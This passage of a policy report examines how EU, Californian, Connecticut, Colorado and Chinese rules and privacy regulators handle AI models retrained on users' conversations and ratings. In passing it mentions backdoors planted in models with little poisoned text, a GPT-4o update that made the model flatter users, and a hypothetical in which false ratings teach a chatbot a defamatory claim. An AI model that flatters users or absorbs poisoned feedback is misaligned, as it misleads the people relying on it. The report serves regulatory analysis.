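The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers of medical AI get changes approved in advance. Congress gave it express authority to do so in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it covers without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the specific changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

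Under the American scheme, the regulator examines the plan before the manufacturer uses it. For hiring tools in the EU, the provider assesses its own plan, without such an outside check. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance. Deployers receive similar instructions under Article 13 of the AI Act.

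Manufacturers were already using such plans before Congress acted. In February 2020 the FDA authorised software from Caption Health that guides medical staff through an ultrasound scan of the heart, and the manufacturer included a plan for future modifications. This shows that a regulator can approve a workable plan. But the manufacturer could list the changes it expected to make because guiding a scan is a narrow task with a measurable result, whereas nobody could list everything a chatbot might learn from its users.

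### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging whether a later change is substantial. The Act relies on documentation instead. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count as general-purpose. As a rough test, a model counts if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count even if its training used more. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

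The Commission treats all later development of a general-purpose model by its original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. On this view, GPT-4o remained one model through its five major updates, including the one that made it flatter users. Giving a retrained model a new name also doesn't make it a new model under the Act.

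According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It then has to document only the modification, including the new training data. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it can use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these amounts as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models.

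Training on user feedback will hardly ever reach that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Suppose a company takes another developer's model with 100 billion weights and trains it on a million rated conversations of 1,000 tokens each. This takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 5,000 times what the company used. Generating and scoring several candidate answers would add to the company's total but still leave it far below the threshold.

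The compute threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, as the Commission intended. But compute is a poor measure of how far users can shift a model's answers, as Souly and colleagues showed by planting backdoors with very little text. A company that used ratings carelessly could accidentally train the bakery claim into its model while staying far below the threshold.

The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Later training by the original provider should count towards this total because it belongs to the same lifecycle. A model released at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore exceed the threshold after another 2 × 10²³. The provider would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on further duties, even if no single update had changed the model much.

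Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model to keep its technical documentation up to date, including details of the training process, the testing and the results. The provider must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give companies that build the model into their own systems a second set of documents, covering the model's capabilities and limitations and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from both requirements. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

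A company that builds a clinic's chatbot could find out from the documentation required by Article 53 that the underlying model learned from consumers' ratings. The company may still not learn of an individual update in time to test it, because Article 53 sets no deadline for revising the documentation after each update. The required information also covers the model as a whole, so the documentation could be complete and current without mentioning specific topics such as painkillers or bakeries.

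Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against intrusion and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The painkiller case could require a report if the developer learned of the overdose. A repeat of GPT-4o's flattery might not, because a flattering answer is not in itself a serious incident, though it could lead to one. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not mention data poisoning, so providers would have to consider it under their general duties on testing, risk and security.

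### What Article 50 tells users

Under Article 50, chatbot users must be told no later than their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article also covers the labelling of AI-generated images, audio and text, and requires notice when a system recognises emotions or sorts people by their biometric data.

None of these rules requires a company to tell users that a model has changed. A company that told a user in May that its chatbot was an AI system would not have to notify that user again in June, even if the developer had retrained the chatbot on millions of ratings in between.

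People affected by high-risk systems get a little more information. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and job applicants must be told when such a system helps to decide about them. Neither duty requires anyone to tell an applicant that the tool's April version was less accurate than its March version. The Act therefore gives information about changes mainly to deployers and authorities, who can test a system better than most applicants can but may have less reason to question a particular decision.

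### Live tests and public arenas

In an A/B test, a developer gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, as Meta did with its heart rewards. Developers also put unreleased models on public arenas such as Chatbot Arena. CERRE asks how the Act applies to these practices, which can both test a model and collect feedback used to change it.

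Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 permits real-world tests of high-risk systems with safeguards including a test plan, registration, supervision and participants' informed consent. CERRE found no equivalent route for general-purpose models. If every arena trial counted as a release, a developer might have to meet all its obligations before learning how good the model was, but if none did, a developer could describe a trial as research even when it exposed a great many people to the model.

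Under the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle, a retrained version of a chatbot model already on the market is still the same model, so the provider already has duties and must keep its documents current during the test. It is less clear whether those duties apply to an entirely new model that first appears on an arena. The Act's definition of making a model available includes supplying it free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, so a new model could meet the definition even if visitors don't pay.

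A live test of a high-risk system might count as research on the next version or as use of a modified system. In the second case, the developer might need a new conformity assessment before the test begins, unless it had planned the change. CERRE wants guidance that protects testing with real users, because it helps developers find faults before a wider release, while ensuring that tests do not expose people to harm. But a live test can also mislead a developer, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

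CERRE's analysis is part of a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Regulators and civil society organisations also took part in the discussions, and the author, Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, takes full responsibility for the conclusions. The companies have an interest in one of the paper's main recommendations, that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification. But the paper also proposes the check on cumulative drift, which would give companies more work, and the legal questions it raises come from the text of the Act, regardless of who funded the discussion.

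### The timetable and the missing guidelines

Many of the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed and will not apply for some time. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

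| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| Telling users that they face an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems released before the high-risk dates get a grace period. The July amendments explain that a provider can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends this protection. The explanation does not mention retraining. If a provider released the hiring tool in November 2027 and retrained it each month, the provider might argue that it had changed only the weights, not the design. If regulators accepted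 this, the tool could keep learning from new applications for years without a conformity assessment. But a regulator could reply that a large enough shift in behaviour is a change of design, whatever caused it.

The European Commission must issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, but the amended text in its *Article 96* sets no deadline for them. They were still forthcoming in June 2026, according to CERRE. The Commission had released other draft guidelines on 19 May, after missing a February deadline. Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that these help companies decide whether a system is high-risk in the first place.

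CERRE suggests that the guidelines should list changes that do and do not count, with numerical thresholds where feasible. It recommends borrowing the method of existing EU guidance on software changes in medical devices, which combines worked examples with a flowchart. For the hiring tool, a useful example would specify whether a fall from 89% to 83% requires a new assessment, and whether one is also required when the average holds steady but the results for women get worse.

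## Laws that require disclosure of user-data training and new versions

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a training-content summary that includes a question about users' conversations. California, Connecticut and China have their own rules on the use of such data, and California also requires a report with each major new version of the most powerful models. None of these laws requires developers to disclose how training on users' data changed a model's answers.

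### What the EU summary asks about users

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, to publish a summary of the model's training content by the time the model goes on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use. The Commission designed the form largely to help copyright holders, but also hoped it would help people exercise their privacy rights and understand how companies use their data.

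Section 2.4 of the form has two yes-or-no questions about users. The first is whether the provider trained the model on "user interactions with the AI model", such as prompts. The second is whether it trained on data from users of its other services, which could include email or a social network. A provider that answers yes must describe those services in general terms and indicate whether the data were text, images, video or audio. The section excludes data that a business customer supplies to adapt a model for a specific purpose.

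The section doesn't mention ratings. A thumbs-up is arguably data from an interaction with the model, so it seems to belong there. But Section 2.6, which covers other sources, lists "human generated data through reinforcement learning" as an example, so a provider could report ratings there without mentioning users.

In Section 1.3, the provider states the month it last collected training data and whether the model is "continuously trained on new or dynamic data after this date". The Commission does not explain how often a provider must train a model for the training to count as continuous. Cursor's five-hour cycle surely would count, but releasing a new version every few months might not.

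In the same section, providers report the amount of training data as one of three very broad ranges, and they may leave changing data sets out of the estimate. For text, the top range starts at 10 trillion tokens. A million rated conversations of 1,000 tokens each would be 0.01% of that, so adding them would not move a model from one range to another.

The compulsory questions do not cover material that a model looks up while answering, unless the model "actively learns from this input data". If a chatbot finds a false claim about a bakery on a website and repeats it, the provider does not have to mention the website. If the provider then trains on that conversation, the conversation counts as training data. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that looked-up material can significantly influence answers, and it lets providers describe this material voluntarily.

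### One update every six months

A provider that trains its model on additional data must update the summary if the new data make it out of date. Updates are due every six months, or sooner if the change to the summary is "materially significant". The updated summary must show its date and, where applicable, link to earlier versions.

If the rules apply to Cursor's Composer, one update of the summary could cover half a year of five-hour training cycles, or as many as 876 versions of the model. Covering many versions at once is reasonable for a document about data, since hundreds of nearly identical summaries would help nobody. But the baker could not use the summary to find out which version first made the false statement.

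A provider that has already reported training on user conversations may also have little to update. It would have to change the date of its latest data, but its answer about user conversations would still be yes whether it had added a thousand or a hundred million. The provider doesn't have to report on the form how much user data went into the model, how heavily user ratings were weighted, when it released each update, or how each update changed the model's answers. The Commission left out the exact mix of data to protect trade secrets.

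Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency laws won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users illustrates the problem. A list of the update's training data could have mentioned users' ratings, but the flattery came partly from how OpenAI combined the reward for those ratings with other changes.

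Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might present new versions as updates to old models to keep this grace period. The worry is plausible because the Commission usually considers a retrained model to be the same model. A company could keep training an older chatbot on its users' conversations until the deadline without publishing a summary.

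The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly and require corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office will not check whether a particular piece of content went into a model, so the baker could not ask it under this rule to look for 400 false ratings.

### Five documents in January 2026

Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched the web, model repositories, legal pages and technical reports in January 2026, about five months after the duty to publish began for new models. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Blankvoort and Pandit work at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, and Gahntz works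 at Mozilla, which funded the study.

They found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish-language project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, resembled the EU form but lacked its title. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents by dividing the form into 242 measures, 14 of which concerned user data. One researcher gave each measure a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and another checked the scores. The team gave important questions more weight and calculated separate results for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss summary for the Apertus models scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33.3% and 24.5% and had no section on user data.

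The other four all scored 100% for transparency on user data, but the researchers marked the usefulness of that section "not applicable" in every case. This is probably because none of the four developers had trained on user data, so they could answer no and leave the rest of the section empty. The study shows that small organisations can complete the form well, but it included no company explaining how it trains on millions of chats.

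Blankvoort and colleagues suggest adding to Section 2.4 either the purpose and legal basis for using people's data or a link to the privacy policy. They also want the AI Office to host every summary on one website. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary.

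### Summaries from the large developers

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. Several large developers published public summaries shortly before then, including OpenAI, which dated its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 29 July and 30 July, respectively. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on 7 August. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and lists another 46 models as missing one.

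The number of missing summaries depends partly on how many models one summary may cover. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which Google says includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The lab's list of missing summaries appears to include the same model. The Commission allows one summary for several versions if its content would be identical for each. The lab objects that Google trained its models in significantly different ways.

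Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, answers yes to both questions about user data in Section 2.4. It explains that Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' use of unreleased models. The summary does not disclose how many user ratings Anthropic used or how much weight they had in training.

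The answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) are more confusing. The company ticked "No" for interactions with the AI model and "Yes" for its other services, which it named as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. One possible reason is that the public could not have talked to GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so any earlier ChatGPT conversations were with older models. Both answers could then be correct, but someone who read only the first would probably conclude that OpenAI had not used chatbot conversations.

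OpenAI also wrote that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If it trains a later release on people's conversations with GPT-6 Astra, the "No" will become wrong even on the narrow reading, and OpenAI will have to correct the summary.

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a date for their latest data but did not answer the question about continuous training. Google gave January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro and added, "We may periodically update models after this date." It did not say whether it had updated any. Google also confirmed that it uses chats with its Gemini apps to train "AI models", without specifying which ones.

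Some developers have published more than one version of their training summary. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July. Five weeks later, xAI issued a second version for Grok 4.6, which it described as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5. These two documents would be more useful for dating a change in Grok's answers than a single summary for the whole model family.

The dates in disclosures can be ambiguous. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its Muse Spark model, gives the last update as "7/8/26". The EU form puts the day first, which would mean 7 August, but the AI Accountability Lab filed its copy under 21 July, so Meta evidently meant 8 July.

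The lab gives most of the large developers middling or poor grades. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. The grades cover the whole form, and many of the lab's complaints concern missing lists of websites, so the grades do not specifically measure how well a company discloses its use of conversations. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, also found that providers do not always fill in the form comparably.

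Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler adds that the office also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Those subjects relate only loosely to user ratings, but the AI Accountability Lab says the office is also investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries.

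### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must post a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system released since January 2022, covering 12 kinds of information (Goodwin, 2026). The law applies to free and paid systems available to Californians. It exempts a few uses, such as flying aircraft and some national defence work.

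A developer that trains on users' conversations would normally have to mention them, although none of the 12 items directly requires it to say whether it does so. This is because it must describe the sources or owners of its data and state whether the data include personal information. It must also give the period in which it collected the data, note if collection is ongoing, and give the dates when it first used each data set.

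AB 2013 comes closer than the EU form to requiring developers to disclose their use of ratings. When a data set has labels, the developer must describe the types of labels, and a thumbs-up attached to an answer is a kind of label. Meta's training-data disclosure says that labels on its data might show topic, safety or "human ratings", among other things. That phrase could refer to ratings from paid annotators or from ordinary users pressing a heart.

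A developer must also post its documentation before it releases a "substantial modification", which the law defines as a new version, new release or other update that materially changes functionality or performance. The definition expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. The law has no exception for changes that the developer planned in advance, unlike the EU's rules on high-risk systems.

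Whether a change is material will often be a matter of judgment. One of Composer's five-hourly updates may make almost no difference, while a hundred of them might make a large one. AB 2013 does not specify when a developer should add such changes together. OpenAI expected the 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so even if the law had already applied, the company might have decided that the update needed no new documentation.

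The words "other update" are broad enough to include a change to the system prompt, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit. But the required documentation covers only training data, so a developer that changed only the system prompt would have nothing new to add.

The first disclosures were brief. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and avoided details about particular data sets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as one source for its systems. This confirms that users contribute, but groups them with people OpenAI pays to produce training data.

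*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that policymakers want these summaries to work like nutrition labels. The comparison is helpful for a model that stays the same after release, but less so for one that keeps training, because its label can become incomplete while people are still using the product.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked a federal court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently stop California's attorney general from enforcing it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes two main arguments. The first is that the law forces xAI to disclose trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property. The second is that it forces the company to speak, in violation of the First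 Amendment.

In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, so developers still had to comply. The judge did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

The strength of xAI's trade-secret argument depends on how much detail California requires in a "high-level summary." If a few general sentences are enough, publishing them would do xAI little harm but would also be of little use to readers. If the state required the names and sizes of individual data sets, the summaries would be more informative and xAI's objection would be stronger.

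Disclosing training on user data is less of a problem than disclosing purchased data or filtering methods. A statement that a company trains on conversations would give competitors almost no useful information, especially as many companies already say so in their privacy policies. How much weight a developer gives each rating is more likely to be a real secret, but AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose it. xAI has also published summaries for the EU since it filed the case, which may make it harder to argue that any general description would be damaging, although the EU and California require different information.

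### Privacy notices in Connecticut

Connecticut has a narrower and simpler rule. Since 1 July 2026, companies subject to the state's privacy law have had to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. The legislature added this requirement in a 2025 amendment, Senate Bill 1295.

This disclosure answers a user's most basic question where a careful user would look. The requirement also applies to companies that do not develop models. A shop that sells its customers' messages to an AI developer for training would have to disclose the sale, even though the EU and California rules would not require it to publish a summary.

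The duty applies to personal data, and Connecticut's definition excludes properly de-identified data. A developer might therefore argue that it need not mention anonymous thumbs-up ratings. The argument is weaker if the ratings come with full conversations, or if the company collected identifiable conversations intending to train on them and removed the names later.

Before companies materially change how they use data they have already collected, they must notify the people affected and give them a chance to withdraw consent to the new use. A company that decided to start training on old chats would probably have to notify its users. But a company that had disclosed the practice from the beginning could release a new model every week without updating its privacy notice.

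### Reports on frontier models in California

A second California law, SB 53, covers the release of powerful models rather than their training data. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators.

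SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a change is big enough to require a report. This lets a developer choose a test that suits its models, and lets outsiders read and criticise that test. But a developer could choose to report only changes that greatly increase dangerous abilities, in which case an update that made a chatbot flatter its users would not require a report.

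The law would do little for the two victims in the hypothetical case. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. A false claim about a bakery and one person's overdose both fall far short of that definition. The release date in a report could still help the baker work out whether the false statement appeared just after a new model was released.

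Developers do not have to disclose in the report whether they trained on conversations or ratings. Many already publish system cards with much of the required information, so they may include the report in the card. The main difference is that California can now seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish the report.

### Colorado's exception for planned learning

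Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 with a rule on planned changes much like the EU's. It covered systems that make, or play a substantial part in, important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Deployers would have had to assess a system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Developers would have had to update a public statement about their systems within the same 90 days.

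Colorado's law defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. It exempted changes that resulted from a system learning after release if the deployer or its contractor had determined them during the first impact assessment and the technical documentation included them. In the EU, the developer plans for these changes, whereas Colorado expected the plan to come from the deployer, who may know less about how the system learns.

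If the employer's first assessment of the hiring tool covered its monthly retraining, an ordinary new version would not have required another assessment until the annual one. The May version, which was eight points less accurate for women than for men, is a harder case because the employer had planned the retraining but could hardly claim to have determined that result in advance.

This exception never took effect. Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which is due to apply from January 2027. The new law drops the annual impact assessments and relies mainly on documentation for deployers and notices to the people affected. The original version is now useful mainly as an example of how a legislature can write an exception for systems that learn.

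### China's rules on chatbots and companions

In China, AI companies have duties to both users and regulators. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to protect users' inputs and usage records. Companies need consent or another legal basis to train on personal information. The measures do not require companies to announce publicly each time they retrain a model.

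TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, calls for companies to tell users prominently when they collect conversation input for training and to give them an easy way to switch this off, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. Under the document, companies should also repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. A national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025.

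Regulators can learn more than users can. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the authorities and update the filing within ten working days if those details change. New weights do not necessarily change those details, so regulators may not be notified of every new version. During an inspection, officials can ask a company to explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. A company that trained on hearts or thumbs-up ratings might then have to explain how it used them.

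Unlike the Western disclosure laws above, the measures also require a company that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, take corrective steps such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities. They forbid content that infringes another person's reputation, and they require companies to give the public a way to complain. The baker could try to use these rules to get the false statement removed without first proving which update had caused it. China also uses these powers to censor political speech, so another country that adopted them unchanged would take on that problem too.

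Rules on human-like AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer emotional interaction. A company needs a user's separate consent before it trains on sensitive personal information from these conversations, such as health details. The user has to agree to this use specifically, so accepting general terms is not enough.

Requiring consent protects users more than Connecticut's line in a privacy notice, because the company can't use their data until they agree. But it protects the person who supplies the data, not the people who later talk to the retrained model. A heart reaction to an AI companion's reply reveals little sensitive information by itself. A company that trained on many of these reactions could still produce a companion that flatters lonely people, even if each of them had kept their private conversations out of training.

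### The laws compared

The table shows how each law treats four things that people may want developers to disclose. The Colorado row describes the 2024 law, which the state replaced before its requirements took effect.

| Law | Does the developer train on conversations or ratings? | When did the model change? | Which signals did it use, and how much did they count? | What did the update change? |
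|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | Yes or no for conversations; ratings not named | Month of latest data; updates to the summary at six-month intervals or sooner | General description of the services that supplied user data; no weights | Not required |
| California, AB 2013 | Indirectly, through data sources and personal information | New documentation before each material change | Types of labels; no weights | Not required |
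| Connecticut, privacy notice | Yes or no for personal data used to train large language models | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Not required | Release date of each new or substantially modified frontier model | Not required | Intended uses; large developers add catastrophic-risk results |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Not specifically | Public statement updated within 90 days of a substantial modification, except for planned learning | Not required | New discrimination risks, mainly in deployers' assessments |
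| China, generative AI rules and standard | Notice to users and a way to switch training off | Filing updated within ten working days if its details change | Regulators can ask about data, labels and algorithms | New safety assessment after an important update, but no public report |
| China, companion rules | Separate consent for sensitive personal information | No notice of each retraining | Not required | No public account of changed answers |

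## What privacy and consumer regulators have ordered

Privacy and consumer regulators have acted against AI developers under laws that predate ChatGPT. They have fined companies, stopped them from training on certain data and ordered them to destroy finished models. Most of these cases concerned whether the company was entitled to use people's data, and very few concerned the model's later output.

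### The private messages behind Lee Luda

The Seoul start-up Scatter Lab released the chatbot Lee Luda, also written Iruda, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. People complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

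Scatter Lab trained the chatbot, Luda, on private messages from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service. People had submitted these conversations for analysis to two Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Between February 2020 and January 2021, the company used about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 of these users for Luda, or more than 15,000 per person, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

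Scatter Lab trained a model on the messages. It also stored about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, and Luda picked its replies from those sentences. A stranger could therefore receive a line that somebody had typed to a partner.

On 28 April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had committed eight violations of the country's privacy act. It ordered the company to correct its practices and pay 103.3 million won ($92,900), or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides the total into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million.

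Scatter Lab argued that its users had consented. Users accepted the apps' privacy policies by logging in, and the policies listed developing new services as one purpose for collecting data. The commission rejected this argument because people who submitted their messages for relationship advice could not have expected them to end up in a chatbot, so Scatter Lab had gone beyond the purpose for which it collected them. Before the ruling, The Korea Times (2021) had similarly criticized the company for notifying users without giving them a choice. The company also did not ask the other people in the conversations, who may never have heard of the apps.

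The data also included information on 200,000 children under 14, and Scatter Lab had uploaded training data containing names to the code-sharing site GitHub, as the business site Verdict reported.

Some of the users sued, and in June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled partly in their favour. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

The commission's reasoning matters for any developer that relies on a vague promise to "improve services", though many privacy policies now mention AI training explicitly. The commission did not base the penalty on Luda's insults, which had started the scandal. If every user had agreed to the training, it would have had much less to object to, even if the chatbot had said the same things.

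### X's posts and the Irish regulator

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking first if it has a valid reason and people's own interests don't outweigh it. A company with a European base answers mainly to the regulator in the country where that base is. For X, Meta and OpenAI, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

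In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) made an urgent application to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (DPC, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). X made this undertaking permanent on 4 September, and the case ended (The Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, 2024) without a judge deciding whether the training was lawful.

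The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for training Grok on public posts, whether it used them for a purpose compatible with the original one, and whether it told people clearly enough. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The inquiry does not cover the extremist replies that Grok gave in July 2025 after a change to its instructions.

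In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images that people had apparently made with Grok without the subjects' consent. This inquiry concerns a model's output, which data protection law can cover because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data, whoever requested it.

In a further dispute that autumn, X suspended its practice of training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. It did so after the DPC objected, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on a POLITICO story. On 4 December the DPC announced that several companies had planned to train on private messages collected through AI agents but had committed not to. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) declared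 such training incompatible with the GDPR, partly because someone who writes to a friend probably does not know that the friend's agent is reading the message, a concern that recalls Lee Luda.

The DPC did not name the companies. It handles much of its AI work through voluntary talks before a product launches, which its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) distinguishes from formal inquiries. Such talks can prevent a practice that an inquiry would take years to judge. But users can't tell from the announcement whether the commitment covers the chatbot they use, and no court has tested the DPC's reading of the law.

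### The European board's opinion on unlawfully trained models

On the day the X case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. It accepted that a developer may rely on legitimate interest for training if it passes a three-step test.

A developer that collects thumbs-up ratings and the conversations they refer to must have a lawful and specific interest, and improving a chatbot's answers will normally qualify. It must also need the data, so it would have to explain why it can't achieve the same result with less, for example by removing names or keeping only the rated answer. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the users', taking into account what they could reasonably expect. A clear notice and an easy way to object count in the developer's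 favour.

The board also said that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the company, restrict the model's use or order the company to erase the data concerned. If the company cannot erase only that data, the regulator can order it to erase the whole data set or even the model, provided this is proportionate. A company that adopts someone else's model should check appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully.

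However, if nobody can realistically extract personal data from the finished model, the board considers it anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to its operation. The earlier breach then does not make using the model unlawful. This makes sense for privacy, but a rating can change a model without leaving any personal data in it. For example, nobody could tell from the bubblier tone of Meta's chatbot which users had clicked the hearts.

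### Meta in the Cologne court

Meta first planned to train on Europeans' data in June 2024, postponed the plan after regulators objected, and announced a new start date of 27 May 2025. It intended to use adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram and their interactions with Meta AI, which it called "flywheel" data. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction.

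On 23 May the court refused the request from the association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. The association had limited its request to the public posts, so the ruling did not decide whether Meta may train on people's chats with its AI. The association had even suggested that Meta could train on the flywheel data instead, as a milder alternative.

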